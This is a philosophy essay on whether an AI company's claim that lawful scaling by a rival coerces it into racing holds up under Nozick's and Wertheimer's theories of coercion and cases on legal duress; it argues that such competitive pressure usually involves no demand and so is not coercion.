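# Can a rival's lawful AI development be a wrongful threat? Testing the claim under moralized theories of coercion

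## What a claim of coercion says and what depends on it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say that they cannot slow down because their competitors will not. The strong form of this claim is that a rival forces them to go faster. The rival lawfully keeps scaling, which means building more capable AI models with more computing power, data and research, and the company concludes that it must keep up or lose its place. Philosophers use "coercion" for one party's control of another's actions through force or threats, and since the late 1960s they have disagreed about exactly what it requires. Whether a rival's lawful scaling can be coercion depends on which account is correct.

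Several developers made the claim publicly in 2026. In February Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from AI. The new version dropped a promise to stop training a model if the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar concerns. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this had not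 yet happened. By September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the United States support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each country, as well as each company, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

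Pressure of that sort is real, but it is weaker than coercion. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party has its own reason to race, even if neither has done anything to the other. A company that says a rival forces it to go faster (call it the pressed developer) is claiming more than this, because coercion requires a coercer. Kiener observes in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that almost all theorists assume that only a person or group, not mere circumstances, can coerce.

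### Proposals, threats, offers and warnings

Kiener separates physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which arranges someone's situation so that they must act in a certain way to avoid harm. Rivals in AI development do not physically coerce one another, so only volitional coercion, which works through proposals, is relevant here.

A proposal is a conditional statement of what one party will do depending on what another does. Berman (2002), in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, gives the basic form as "Unless you x, I will y." Threats and offers both take this form, so you can't distinguish them by wording alone. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a company selling the only drug that will save you. Philosophers distinguish them by comparing the result of refusal with some other situation, called the baseline.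 A proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than the baseline for refusing a demand, and an offer if refusing would leave them no worse off. In everyday English a flood or a disease can also be a threat, but here the term applies only to proposals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a procedure for comparing a proposal with the baseline. It considers what happens if the recipient complies and what happens if they refuse, and compares the outcome they like less with the baseline. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline and an offer if it is not. A robber's victim would rather hand over their valuables than keep them and be hurt. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. A travel salesman's customer would rather pay and get a holiday than not pay and get none. But people who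 don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so the salesman has made an offer. Proposals that promise a benefit for compliance and a harm for refusal, called "throffers", count as threats because refusal still leaves the recipient below the baseline.

A warning can use the same words as a threat, but it reports harm that will come whether or not anyone reports it, and it makes no demand. The university ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the example of "One more step, and you are dead!", which is a threat when a gunman shouts it and a warning when the speaker is a passer-by who has noticed a loose rock overhead.

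It is harder to tell a threat from a warning when the speaker controls the harm. An employer who tells workers that the business will close if they vote for a union is making a threat if he would rather stay open and commits to closing only to swing the vote. He is giving a warning if he would prefer closing to running a unionized business and speaks only to inform them. A case in between is the employer who would close a unionized business anyway and truthfully says so in order to swing the vote. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article "Coercion" began the modern debate, thought that in such a case the announcement is meant to deter but the closing is not. Similarly, a teacher may tell a lazy student that he is going to fail in order to make him work, but the teacher does not fail him in order to deter laziness. Critics can reply that an announcement made to change someone's behavior is already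 close to a threat. This dispute matters here because competitors often announce plans that they would carry out in any case, and are also glad when others react to them.

The distinction between the two also matters morally. The philosopher Scott Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is a different kind of wrong from a lie about a danger from another source, and likely a worse one.

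### Nozick's conditions

Nozick tried to state exactly when one party, P, coerces another, Q. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, P coerces Q if and only if all of the following hold:

1. P wants to stop Q from choosing some action, A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
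4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

In a street robbery, P is the robber, Q is the victim, and A is keeping the wallet. P threatens Q with a gun to prevent A, and Q believes the threat and gives up the wallet to avoid being shot. If Q instead thought the gun was fake and handed over the money out of pity, Q would have given it away without being coerced, because Q would not have acted to avoid the threatened harm.

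Nozick arrived at his fuller list of conditions for coercion by considering odd cases, two of which bear on competition. In the first, someone says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off," and the other person falls silent because talking would be pointless. Nozick denied that this is coercion, because continuing to talk would not have left that person worse off. He therefore required that the person threatened would be worse off doing the act and facing the consequence than not doing it.

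The second concerns P's purpose. Suppose a robber has bet a friend that the victim will refuse to pay, and really will shoot if the victim refuses. The robber hopes for refusal, so the first condition in the list fails, yet a victim who pays has surely been coerced. Nozick needed a slightly different condition, that part of P's reason for attaching the consequence to A is to make A seem worse to Q. P need not want Q to comply, but P must aim at Q's choice in this sense. Harm that P causes for unrelated reasons does not meet this condition, however much it changes what Q does.

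The account has drawn two objections. The first is to its fifth condition, which requires coercion to succeed; if Q defies the threat, P has only attempted coercion. Most theorists agree with this condition, but others think of coercion as a technique that a person can use without success. The second objection is more serious. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson points out that the conditions on P alone do not separate an armed robber from a bookseller. A bookseller who raises the price of a first edition also "threatens" to withhold something unless the buyer does as asked, and also means this to affect the buyer's choice. To rule the bookseller out, one has to know already what makes a proposal a threat, so the whole account depends on the baseline.

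### Which baseline?

Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. "Expected" is ambiguous, as his best-known example shows. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does A.

Whether the owner's proposal to spare the slave a beating if he does A is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. The predictive baseline is what one would expect to happen without the proposal. The slave would be beaten anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the proposal is an offer. The moral baseline is what would happen if people acted as morality requires. Nobody would then beat the slave at all, so refusing leaves him worse off than the baseline and the proposal is a threat. Most people think that a slave who does A to escape the beating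 is coerced, which favors the moral baseline in this case.

Nozick used the moral baseline only in some cases. When the moral and nonmoral baselines differ, he said, the right one is whichever the recipient of the proposal prefers, and the slave would prefer a world without beatings. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should settle the matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed that they always settle it. That seems to count too much as coercion. Workers might prefer to be paid without working, and customers might prefer free electricity, yet hardly anyone thinks that an employer who dismisses shirkers or a utility that cuts off non-payers is coercing anyone. The *Coercion* handout instead keeps the baseline morally neutral and describes the slave owner's proposal as an immoral offer. This preserves the neat definition but implies that the owner does not threaten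 the slave, which is hard to accept.

The predictive baseline also doesn't always give a clear answer. Suppose a passer-by will pull a drowning man out of the water only for a price. This is a threat if people in that place routinely rescue the drowning, because the passer-by would be withholding help the man could have counted on, but it is an offer if people routinely walk past. A change in local habits would therefore turn one into the other, even if the man's situation and the terms of the bargain stayed the same.

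### Moralized and non-moralized theories

On a moralized theory, a proposal coerces only if it is morally wrongful. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" therefore coerces, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. A non-moralized theory identifies coercion without first deciding who acted wrongly, using factors such as the harm threatened or one party's power over the other. On such a theory, the second employer may be coercing the employee despite having a right to make the demand.

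Each side claims that its view fits ordinary judgment. Defenders of moralized theories point to the two employers. Their opponents point to a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer acts legitimately, yet still seems to coerce the gunman as surely as a robber coerces a victim. Alan Wertheimer's theory, the best-known moralized one, requires both a wrongful proposal and a recipient who has no reasonable choice except to give in. If a moralized theory is right, a pressed developer who says "my rival coerced me" is accusing the rival of a wrong, and that accusation needs its own support. On a non-moralized theory, the claim can be true even if the rival has done nothing wrong.

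### What the claim is for

People make claims of coercion for different purposes, and a threat that is enough for one may not be enough for another. Kiener, drawing on Berman, distinguishes three purposes: to show that someone interfered wrongfully with another person, to reduce the blame a person deserves for something they did under threat, and to void consent, as when someone signs a contract at gunpoint. Kiener's example is a threat to break your window unless you kill someone. Making that threat may well be wrongful interference, but it would barely reduce your blame for the killing, because killing is far more serious than a broken window. A threat to your window also need not void your signature on a contract, because you might have had other ways out or been able to claim compensation afterwards. Theorists disagree about whether the three uses share one set of conditions, applied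 more or less strictly, or involve different kinds of coercion. Berman takes the second view. For instance, whether the threat succeeded matters when deciding whether to blame the person who gave in, but need not matter when deciding whether the threatener did wrong.

Developers under competitive pressure usually make the claim for the second purpose, to explain their own conduct to people who think it reckless. They seldom make it to sue a rival for interference or to escape a contract. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes both the pressure and the blame. Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion to be spent on scaling AI over five years, and the leading labs can profit from that spending only by outpacing competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, said that the researchers and employees involved in scaling "are doing something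 wrong". Developers who say their rivals leave them no choice are answering that charge.

Such a reply could reduce blame as either an excuse or a justification. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but claims that they could not control it or did not intend it. Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was permissible, or even required, in the circumstances. People whose will breaks down under a threat have an excuse, but most people who yield to threats do so deliberately, after weighing the alternatives, and so need a justification. A company that revises a published policy and defends the revision in interviews is in the second group. It has to show that the pressure was grave enough to warrant what it did, and the more its critics are right about the dangers of scaling, the graver that pressure must have been.

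How readily people accept a plea of coercion affects how much coercion there will be. If they easily forgive those who give in to threats, giving in becomes more reasonable and would-be coercers have more to gain by threatening. But leniency toward victims of bad weather does not make bad weather more common. This is one reason to ask whether a developer under pressure faces a coercer or only hard circumstances before deciding how much blame the pressure removes.

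## Wertheimer's test and other theories that require wrongdoing

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) contains the best-known test for distinguishing coercion from the pressure of hard circumstances. The test has two prongs, and a claim of coercion must pass both.

Under the proposal prong, the alleged coercer must make a wrongful threat, meaning that refusing would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. Wertheimer thought that this often depends on whether carrying out the threat would violate the recipient's rights (p. 217). Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, borrow two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty that isolate this prong. A customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one case he threatens to stop coming unless the owner lets him in, and in the other he threatens to spread false rumors. Either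 action would cost the club $1,000 in profit, so the owner is under the same pressure in both cases, and he gives in each time. But the customer has a right to stop coming and no right to spread false rumors, and all three philosophers agree that the owner's consent is invalid only in the second case.

Wertheimer's choice prong also requires that the recipient have no reasonable choice except to give in, since a threat can be wrongful but trivial. He described this as being entitled to yield and then be free of the usual moral and legal consequences of the act (p. 267). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a threatened beating might leave someone "no choice" but to sign a contract, though not to commit a murder.

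The first prong therefore determines whether a proposal is coercive, and the second whether it reduced the responsibility of the person who gave in. In principle, a rival could make a coercive proposal to a developer, and the developer could still deserve full blame for its response.

Kiener and Patterson object to reading the choice prong so that an alternative is reasonable whenever it is about as good as giving in. Suppose a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfill a government contract, and its usual supplier demands five times the normal price. Paying would be crippling, and missing the deadline would be about equally bad. Refusing would therefore be reasonable, yet Kiener and Patterson think the supplier coerces a manufacturer who pays. They use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure, the gap between the cost of refusing and the cost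 of complying, and coercive burden, the sum of the two. Here the pressure is moderate but the burden is high. The case fits Wertheimer's wording if a "reasonable alternative" must be acceptable in itself, not just as good as giving in.

### Why Wertheimer started from the courts

Wertheimer drew both prongs from court decisions. His book has seven chapters on particular areas of law, from contracts and wills to plea bargaining and criminal duress, before the two chapters called *Coercive Proposals*. Court cases gave him realistic examples, and he thought judges in very different fields had arrived at much the same theory, that a threat coerces only if it is immoral and the victim is entitled to give in to it.

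In contract law, judges must separate duress from hard bargaining, since almost every deal involves some pressure. Kiener and Patterson describe the three-part test that American courts use for economic duress. The defendant must have made a threat or acted, the threat or act must have been wrongful, and it must have left the claimant no reasonable alternative. This is close to Wertheimer's test, except that it lists the threat as a separate part. The courts' test excludes pressure that the other party did not create. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a court refused to undo the sale of a painting that its owners had sold to secure their own safety, because the danger did not come from the defendant.

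Plea bargaining is a harder case. A prosecutor offers a light sentence for a guilty plea, and a defendant who refuses risks a severe one. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* explains that such a proposal at least plausibly leaves the defendant no choice, yet a waiver of rights is valid only if it is voluntary. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes*, a prosecutor offered a man five years in prison if he pleaded guilty to forgery, and said he would otherwise also charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a life sentence. According to White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, the US Supreme Court allowed this because the prosecutor was free to bring the extra charge anyway. The defendant was under severe pressure, but the proposal was not wrongful.

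The criminal defense of duress is relevant to the choice prong because courts must decide which crimes a given threat can excuse. Blackmail is relevant to the proposal prong because the blackmailer often threatens to do something legal.

Judges also have other aims, such as keeping contracts predictable, and this limits what a test drawn from their decisions can show. Anderson accepts that Wertheimer may have described the law correctly, because legislatures and judges can define an improper threat as they like. But he argues that anyone who wants to defend the law's view, not just report it, needs a moral argument.

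### Choosing a baseline to suit the purpose

Wertheimer thought the right baseline depends on what one wants to find out. In Nozick's slave case, a friend advising the slave would use the predictive baseline and call the owner's proposal an offer worth taking. Someone deciding whether the slave deserves blame for what he did in return would use the moral baseline and call the proposal a threat. Anderson notes that, on Wertheimer's view, some true claims of coercion might involve no moral judgment.

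Feinberg's example of the lecherous millionaire is less clear. A woman cannot afford an operation that her child desperately needs, and a millionaire says he will pay for it if she sleeps with him. If she refuses, she is no worse off than she expected to be, but she is worse off than she ought to be if he should have helped anyway. Wertheimer thought there is no single right answer to whether this proposal is an offer.

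This flexibility lets people pick whichever baseline gives the verdict they want. To avoid this, they should decide the purpose first and then keep to the baseline that suits it. For developers defending themselves against blame, that is the moral baseline. A company that measures its loss against the market share it expected to keep is using the predictive baseline, so it can show that it was under pressure but not that anyone wronged it.

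Under the moral baseline, a just state's threat to enforce its laws does not seem to be coercion, although most people regard law enforcement as a standard example of it. A mafia that destroys your property because you didn't pay for protection leaves you worse off than you ought to be, but a just state that confiscates your property because you didn't pay your taxes arguably does not. The legal philosopher William Edmundson accepted that just laws, properly enforced, may not be coercive. Wertheimer instead allowed for justified coercion, which is consistent if the proposal prong requires only a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning an act that is wrong in one respect, even if other considerations justify it overall.

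### Haksar and Berman

Two theories closely related to Wertheimer's use no baseline. They focus on the act the threatener proposes to carry out, rather than on how the recipient's situation compares with some other one.

Vinit Haksar argued in 1976 that because it is wrong to violate a moral duty, it is also wrong to be ready to violate one, and that people who make coercive threats are normally ready to do so. White raises two problems. First, suppose Gray tells Black that she will break his finger unless he gives her some information, but she is bluffing and so is not ready to do it. Haksar thought a bluff is wrong because it is deceptive, but Black's complaint seems to be the same whether or not Gray means the threat, and it is not mainly that she lied to him. Second, if Gray threatens to hurt someone else, Blue, unless Black gives her the information, her readiness to do it could only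 wrong Blue. But Black also has a complaint, because he is the one she is trying to control.

In Mitchell Berman's version, a threat puts improper pressure on someone when it would be impermissible for the threatener to carry it out, whatever the threatener's state of mind. Permissibility is judged within a particular system of norms, such as law or morality, so the same threat could be legally proper and morally improper. Berman meant this as an account of wrongful coercion, not of coercion in general. It usually gives the same results as Wertheimer's test. Under both, an employer who may fire people for being late may threaten to fire them for it, and a robber who may not shoot you may not threaten to.

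### Anderson's objection and the replies to it

Anderson reduces these theories to the principle that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to threaten to do it. He thinks that Wertheimer needs some such principle as much as Berman does, and that it is false. His counterexamples are acts that are clearly wrong but make poor threats, such as lying to someone about an important matter, picking their pocket, or spying on them through their bedroom window. If someone threatened to pick your pocket, you could move your wallet or call the police, so the threat would make the theft easier to prevent. Beating someone up is not so much worse than picking their pocket, but threatening a beating is far worse than threatening a theft that the victim can easily avoid. So the wrongness of a threat does not simply follow from the wrongness of the act.

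One could object that even these threats would be wrong if they were credible. Anderson grants that one could invent circumstances that would make them credible, but he thinks those circumstances explain the wrong. A threat is credible when people commonly carry out acts of that kind, or when the threatener gives the target reason to believe he can carry it out. The target must also be unable to dodge the harm or retaliate easily, and must have some reason to expect that complying will prevent the harm. Together these conditions amount to power over the target. A mugger seldom has to prove that he will shoot, because his victim knows what other muggers have done. Anderson concludes that threats wrong people by using this kind of power to restrict what they can do. His wider theory of coercion also centers on the coercer's power.

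Anderson considers one case that seems to support the principle without any appeal to power. J has promised K something and now threatens to break the promise unless K does something extra. Anderson replies that J may already have broken the promise by making the threat, since K can no longer rely on it. If not, whether J wrongs K depends on the details. Companies often reopen signed contracts, with an unspoken threat of breach, when circumstances change or the terms prove disastrous, and this does not always wrong the other party.

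Defenders of moralized theories have a reply that Anderson does not discuss. Under Wertheimer's choice prong, the pickpocket's threat does not coerce anyone who can defeat it by moving their wallet, because they have a reasonable alternative. Anderson's examples count against a general principle about threats, but they count much less against a test that also requires the victim to have no reasonable alternative.

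Another reply, from White, is to weaken the principle. He argues that threatening to do something wrong is itself presumptively wrong, but that threats can be wrong in other ways too. He supports the presumption with pairs of cases that differ in little except whether the threatened act is permissible. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports on time, but may not threaten to slash his tires, even if he would much rather lose his tires than his job. A private investigator may refuse to look into the theft of your jewels unless you pay $1,000, but a police detective may not, because the detective has a duty to investigate.

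Power alone cannot explain the first pair, since the supervisor can do the employee more harm by firing him. Anderson could answer that the power he has in mind usually rests on a willingness to use violence or seriously violate people's rights. But deciding which acts violate rights requires the sort of moral judgment that he hoped to avoid.

White also explains why the threatened act should matter. Each adult is responsible for making sure their own acts are permissible. A mugger who says "your money or your life" leaves it to the victim to make sure the mugger doesn't commit murder, a responsibility the victim shouldn't have to bear. People who threaten a third party, as Gray does when she threatens Blue, shift responsibility in the same way. So do bluffers, which solves the problem Haksar had with them. Someone who merely warns of another person's violence doesn't shift any of their own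 responsibility.

This weaker principle is more plausible than the one Anderson attacks, and it preserves the link between a wrongful act and a wrongful threat. But it means that showing the threatened act is permissible is not enough to show that the threat is permissible.

### Blackmail, and why "lawful" does not settle "permissible"

An act can be lawful and still wrong. Someone who promises to look after a sick friend and then doesn't bother breaks no law but wrongs the friend. A threat to do something like that could fail Berman's test in morality but pass it in law.

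Blackmail is more puzzling because the threatened act may be morally permissible as well as lawful. If Red knows that Gold is having an affair, he may be free to tell Gold's spouse or to say nothing, but it is still wrong for him to demand money for his silence. Kiener and Patterson draw this distinction in Wertheimer's terms. The morality of actions concerns the threatened act by itself, and the morality of proposals concerns using that act to back up a demand. In an English case from 1937, the judge Lord Atkin said that a blackmailer must justify "not the threat, but the demand of money". English criminal law now has a two-part version of this idea, under which a demand with menaces is blackmail unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it.

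White thinks Red has given up a different responsibility, which is to judge conscientiously whether to tell. Telling Gold's spouse would cause great pain, so Red should consider whether there is good enough reason to do it. Instead he lets the decision depend on whether Gold pays. If Red threatened to tell unless Gold confessed to her spouse herself, this objection would mostly disappear, because his demand would fit the reasons that could justify telling. White thinks people can even coerce by threatening harm to themselves, as when an author threatens to burn the only copy of his manuscript unless someone goes on a date with him.

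A threat can also be wrongful even when the threatener has a right to what they demand. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke* (1954), a company got a man to agree to pay an alleged debt by threatening him with criminal prosecution over an unrelated matter. The court held that such an agreement is void even if the debt is real. People may report crimes and collect debts, but they may not threaten to report a crime in order to collect a debt.

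### Lawful-act duress in English law

In English contract law, a party can cancel a contract if the other side obtained it by an illegitimate threat. In rare cases a threat to do something lawful is illegitimate, which lawyers call lawful-act duress. The leading decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021).

Times Travel, a Birmingham travel agent, sold almost nothing but tickets for the airline's flights to Pakistan, and no other airline flew there directly from the UK. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end its contract with Times Travel and cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. Both steps were within its rights, but the cut would soon have put Times Travel out of business. The airline then offered a new contract under which the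 agent gave up any claim to past commission, and refused to let a director take a draft away to get legal advice. Times Travel signed, and later sued to cancel the contract and recover the money. The main sum in dispute was more than £1.2 million.

The trial judge ruled for Times Travel, but the Court of Appeal reversed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal. Everyone agreed that Times Travel signed because of the airline's threat and had no reasonable alternative. That satisfied Wertheimer's choice prong, so only the legitimacy of the threat was in dispute. Some scholars wanted to abolish lawful-act duress, but the justices all accepted that it exists and disagreed only about what it requires.

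Lord Hodge, with whom three of the other justices agreed, took the narrower view. He found that claims had succeeded in only two kinds of case. In the first, someone used their knowledge of a crime by the claimant or a close relative to extract a personal benefit. In the second, someone exposed to a legal claim used reprehensible means to make the other party vulnerable and then made them drop the claim. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the former chairman of a collapsed company used forgery and false evidence to block a plan that its liquidators needed in order to raise money. As a court deadline approached, the liquidators agreed not to pursue him if he stopped. The judges set the agreement aside. Lord Hodge thought the airline had done nothing comparable. Cutting the ticket allocation was a hard-nosed use of monopoly power, and English law has no general duty of good faith in contracting and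 no doctrine against unequal bargaining power.

Lord Burrows concentrated on the demand. He would treat a demand to give up a legal claim as illegitimate if the party making it had deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe that it had a defense to the claim. The airline met the first condition but not the second. The trial judge had found that it owed the main commission but had no reason to doubt that it sincerely believed otherwise. If it had known that it owed the money, Lord Burrows would have let Times Travel cancel the contract, but Lord Hodge would not. Lord Hodge pointed out that a company may demand an exorbitant price for doing business at all, and he saw no difference in principle between demanding money and demanding that someone drop a claim. Lord Burrows answered that bad faith can be judged only against an existing legal right,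 and that without this limit every tough negotiator would be guilty of duress.

As a moral test, Lord Burrows's view is more convincing and closer to Wertheimer's. An airline that used its monopoly to escape a debt it knew it owed would be attacking a right the agent already had. Lord Hodge's reasons are mostly about what courts should do. He worried about uncertainty in commerce and thought Parliament should regulate bargaining power. He quoted the legal scholar Jack Beatson, who conceded that the usual approach leaves "many forms of socially objectionable conduct unchecked". A company that wins a duress case has therefore not shown that it behaved well. But both judges accepted that commercial self-interest normally justifies a demand. That is a reasonable starting point in morality too, so someone who claims a competitor's self-interested conduct is coercive needs to point to something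 more than self-interest.

### The test as a procedure

If one first looks for a demand, as American courts do, the two-prong test has three steps. A coercion claim that fails any step is false on Wertheimer's theory, though the pressure may still matter morally in some other way.

1. Find the demand. Say who made the proposal, to whom, and what the recipient had to do to avoid the harm. The typical mistake is to treat pressure from circumstances, or harm that someone causes for unrelated reasons, as if it were a threat. Times Travel faced a demand to give up its claims, but a shop that loses customers to a better shop across the street usually faces no demand at all.

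2. Find the wrong and its victim. Consider first whether the threatened act is wrong, and if it isn't, whether it is wrong to use it to back up this demand. Then say who is wronged, in the sense that someone has breached a duty owed to that person. One typical mistake is to stop as soon as the act proves to be lawful. Another is to show that the act is bad for the world and conclude that it wrongs the recipient. On White's account, a threat to harm other people can wrong the recipient too, but only because the threatener is using it to control what the recipient does. That route is closed if the first step found no demand.

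3. Check the alternatives. Ask whether the recipient could have refused, gone to court or found another way out at an acceptable cost. Then ask whether the threat was serious enough to entitle them to do what they did. The typical mistake is to treat a lack of alternatives as proof of coercion, when it shows only that the recipient was in a desperate position. People also often forget the second question. A threat that would excuse signing a bad contract may be far too small to excuse putting others in danger.

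## Step one: is the rival making a demand?

Suppose a company trains the largest model yet, announces it in a blog post and starts selling access. It doesn't contact its competitors or ask anything of them. One competitor had planned several more months of safety testing for its next model. It cuts the testing short, and its chief executive says the rival left it no choice.

In Nozick's notation, P is the rival, Q is the pressed developer, and A, the act that Q gives up, is keeping to its slower schedule. His six simplified conditions apply as follows, in the order given earlier.

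1. The rival does not aim to stop the pressed developer from keeping to its schedule, so this condition fails. It would win more customers if the developer did keep to it.
2. The rival does communicate something, so this holds loosely. The announcement reaches the pressed developer, but the rival wrote it for customers and investors.
3. The rival ties no consequence to the pressed developer's schedule, so this fails. It will sell its model either way.
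4. The pressed developer finds the announcement credible, so this holds. But it believes only that the model exists and works well, not that the rival will respond to its schedule in any particular way.
5. The pressed developer abandons its schedule, so this holds.
6. The pressed developer does not hurry in order to make the rival hold back, so this fails. Hurrying may reduce what it loses, but the rival is just as likely to sell its model.

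The conditions that hold would also hold for a captain who hears a storm forecast and stays in port.

In a proposal, what P does must depend on what Q does. A robber hurts a victim who refuses and spares one who pays, but the rival sells its model whether the pressed developer keeps to its schedule or hurries, so the rival has made neither a threat nor an offer. The pressed developer could reply to the third condition that its losses depend on what it does, since it will keep more customers if it hurries. That isn't enough for a proposal, because the captain's losses also depend on whether he sails.

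Feinberg's description of the coercer's role fits a robber better than it fits the rival. Feinberg requires the coercer to have intervened in the victim's options to control the relevant "option-switches", and in particular to be able to close off the option of refusing and also escaping the harm. A robber can set the switch either way, depending on whether the victim pays. The rival has arguably closed off the pressed developer's option of going slowly and keeping every customer, but it doesn't propose to restore that option on any terms.

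It would also be odd to count such pressure as coercion, because two developers could then be coercing each other without either having asked for anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies and states should not try to beat one another to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, partly because racing changes an opponent's view of its own incentives and may cause it to start racing too. A pressed developer that speeds up then puts its rival under the same kind of pressure. Mutual coercion is possible, as when two nuclear powers deter each other from attacking, but in that case each side makes clear what the other must not do.

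### Dangers, warnings and announcements

The race argument gets much of its force from using "threat" in two senses. A company can truthfully call a rival's model a threat to its business, meaning a danger. If it then says it acted under threat, it implies that someone made a proposal that included a demand, and nobody made that demand.

Typical descriptions of the race contain no demand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that respond to a competitor's breakthrough with quick releases of their own, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that US competition law should make room for developers to cooperate on safety. He quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who call the race to the bottom a collective action problem. This problem has the same form as the prisoner's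 dilemma described earlier. Both accounts describe incentives, and both could be correct even if no developer has threatened another.

Philosophers guard against the same confusion. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) excludes from his analysis what he calls "plain threats", statements that P will act against Q's interests whatever Q does. An executive who vows to drive a competitor out of business makes only a plain threat, not a threat in the sense used here, unless the competitor could do something to prevent it. In an earlier article, Anderson uses the awkward term "demand/threat" because he thinks each of the usual words tends to hide one of the two parts.

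Anderson uses an example to explain how a threat differs from a warning. N intends, for reasons of his own, to beat up M if and only if M does a certain thing. L, who has no responsibility for this plan, learns of it and tells M. Her warning may put M under great pressure, but she doesn't wrong him and may be doing him a favor. L only reports a situation that already exists, whereas someone who makes a threat creates the situation. Anderson adds that L may have her own reasons to be pleased about N's plan, and that this need not change how we judge her warning. Likewise, a company does not threaten its rivals merely by enjoying their worry about its new model.

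A launch announcement doesn't quite fit either description. The rival is the source of the harm, unlike L, but it doesn't create the pressure by speaking, as someone making a threat does. If it had released the model without a word, the pressed developer would have started losing customers as soon as they tried the model. A robber who says nothing may still be dangerous, but his victim has no way to comply. The announcement is at most a warning, and often not even that, since it describes a product and competitors have to work out what they stand to lose.

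If a company overstates its progress and a competitor rushes out a model in response, the competitor can fairly complain that the company misled it. On Anderson's account, this resembles a false warning, which wrongs people by manipulating what they believe. He doubts that the wrong is greater when the invented danger is an attack by another person than when it is a natural disaster. So the competitor's complaint is about deception, and it would have much the same complaint against a journalist who made up the same claim.

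### What the rival wants

The rival's wishes matter because coercion, as most people understand it, imposes one person's will on another. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson stresses that the coercer chooses whom to target, what to demand and what to threaten, and can raise the threat if the first one fails. When the two parties want different things, the coercer's power makes the coercer more likely to prevail. In the AI race, pressure from a rival usually makes the other developer go faster, though the rival would be better off if that developer slowed down or quit. The rival has hardly imposed its will by bringing about a result it would have preferred to avoid.

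That alone doesn't settle the matter, because Nozick's robber with the bet also hopes for the opposite of what he demands. But he threatens to shoot in order to make refusing look worse, and the rival has no such purpose. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond makes this kind of purpose central to his account, in which people who make threats propose to bring about a consequence because it is unwelcome to the recipient. Anderson thinks this account is too broad, since it could count mere rudeness as coercion. Yet even this account excludes ordinary scaling, because the rival sells its model to make money and would do so just as gladly if its competitors didn't mind.

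A rival could want a competitor to speed up, perhaps hoping that it will overspend or damage its reputation with a faulty release. That would be provocation, as when a chess player lures an opponent into a rash attack. The player wants the attack and helps to cause it, but doesn't threaten any harm if the opponent declines.

A more realistic possibility is that a company scales partly to make others join it, sell to it or give up. It might build enormous data centers to convince smaller companies that competing is hopeless. It would then be trying to influence their choices, so Nozick's first condition would hold. Whether the third also holds depends on what the company would do if they gave in. If it would build the data centers anyway, a competitor that gives up does so because it expects to lose. But if the company says, "Sell to us, or we will give away a copy of your product for free,"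 and would not otherwise give it away, it is making a proposal with a demand attached, which passes this step.

Even so, it would not support the usual complaint. The company demanded that its competitor sell, and a competitor that speeds up instead has refused. Even if a threat can be coercive without succeeding, the company didn't demand the hurried release. If a mugger threatens a man who then buys a gun, the threat explains the purchase and may justify it, but the mugger didn't coerce him into buying the gun. The competitor could argue that it was defending itself, but that is a different argument from coercion and has its own limits, especially where the defense endangers bystanders.

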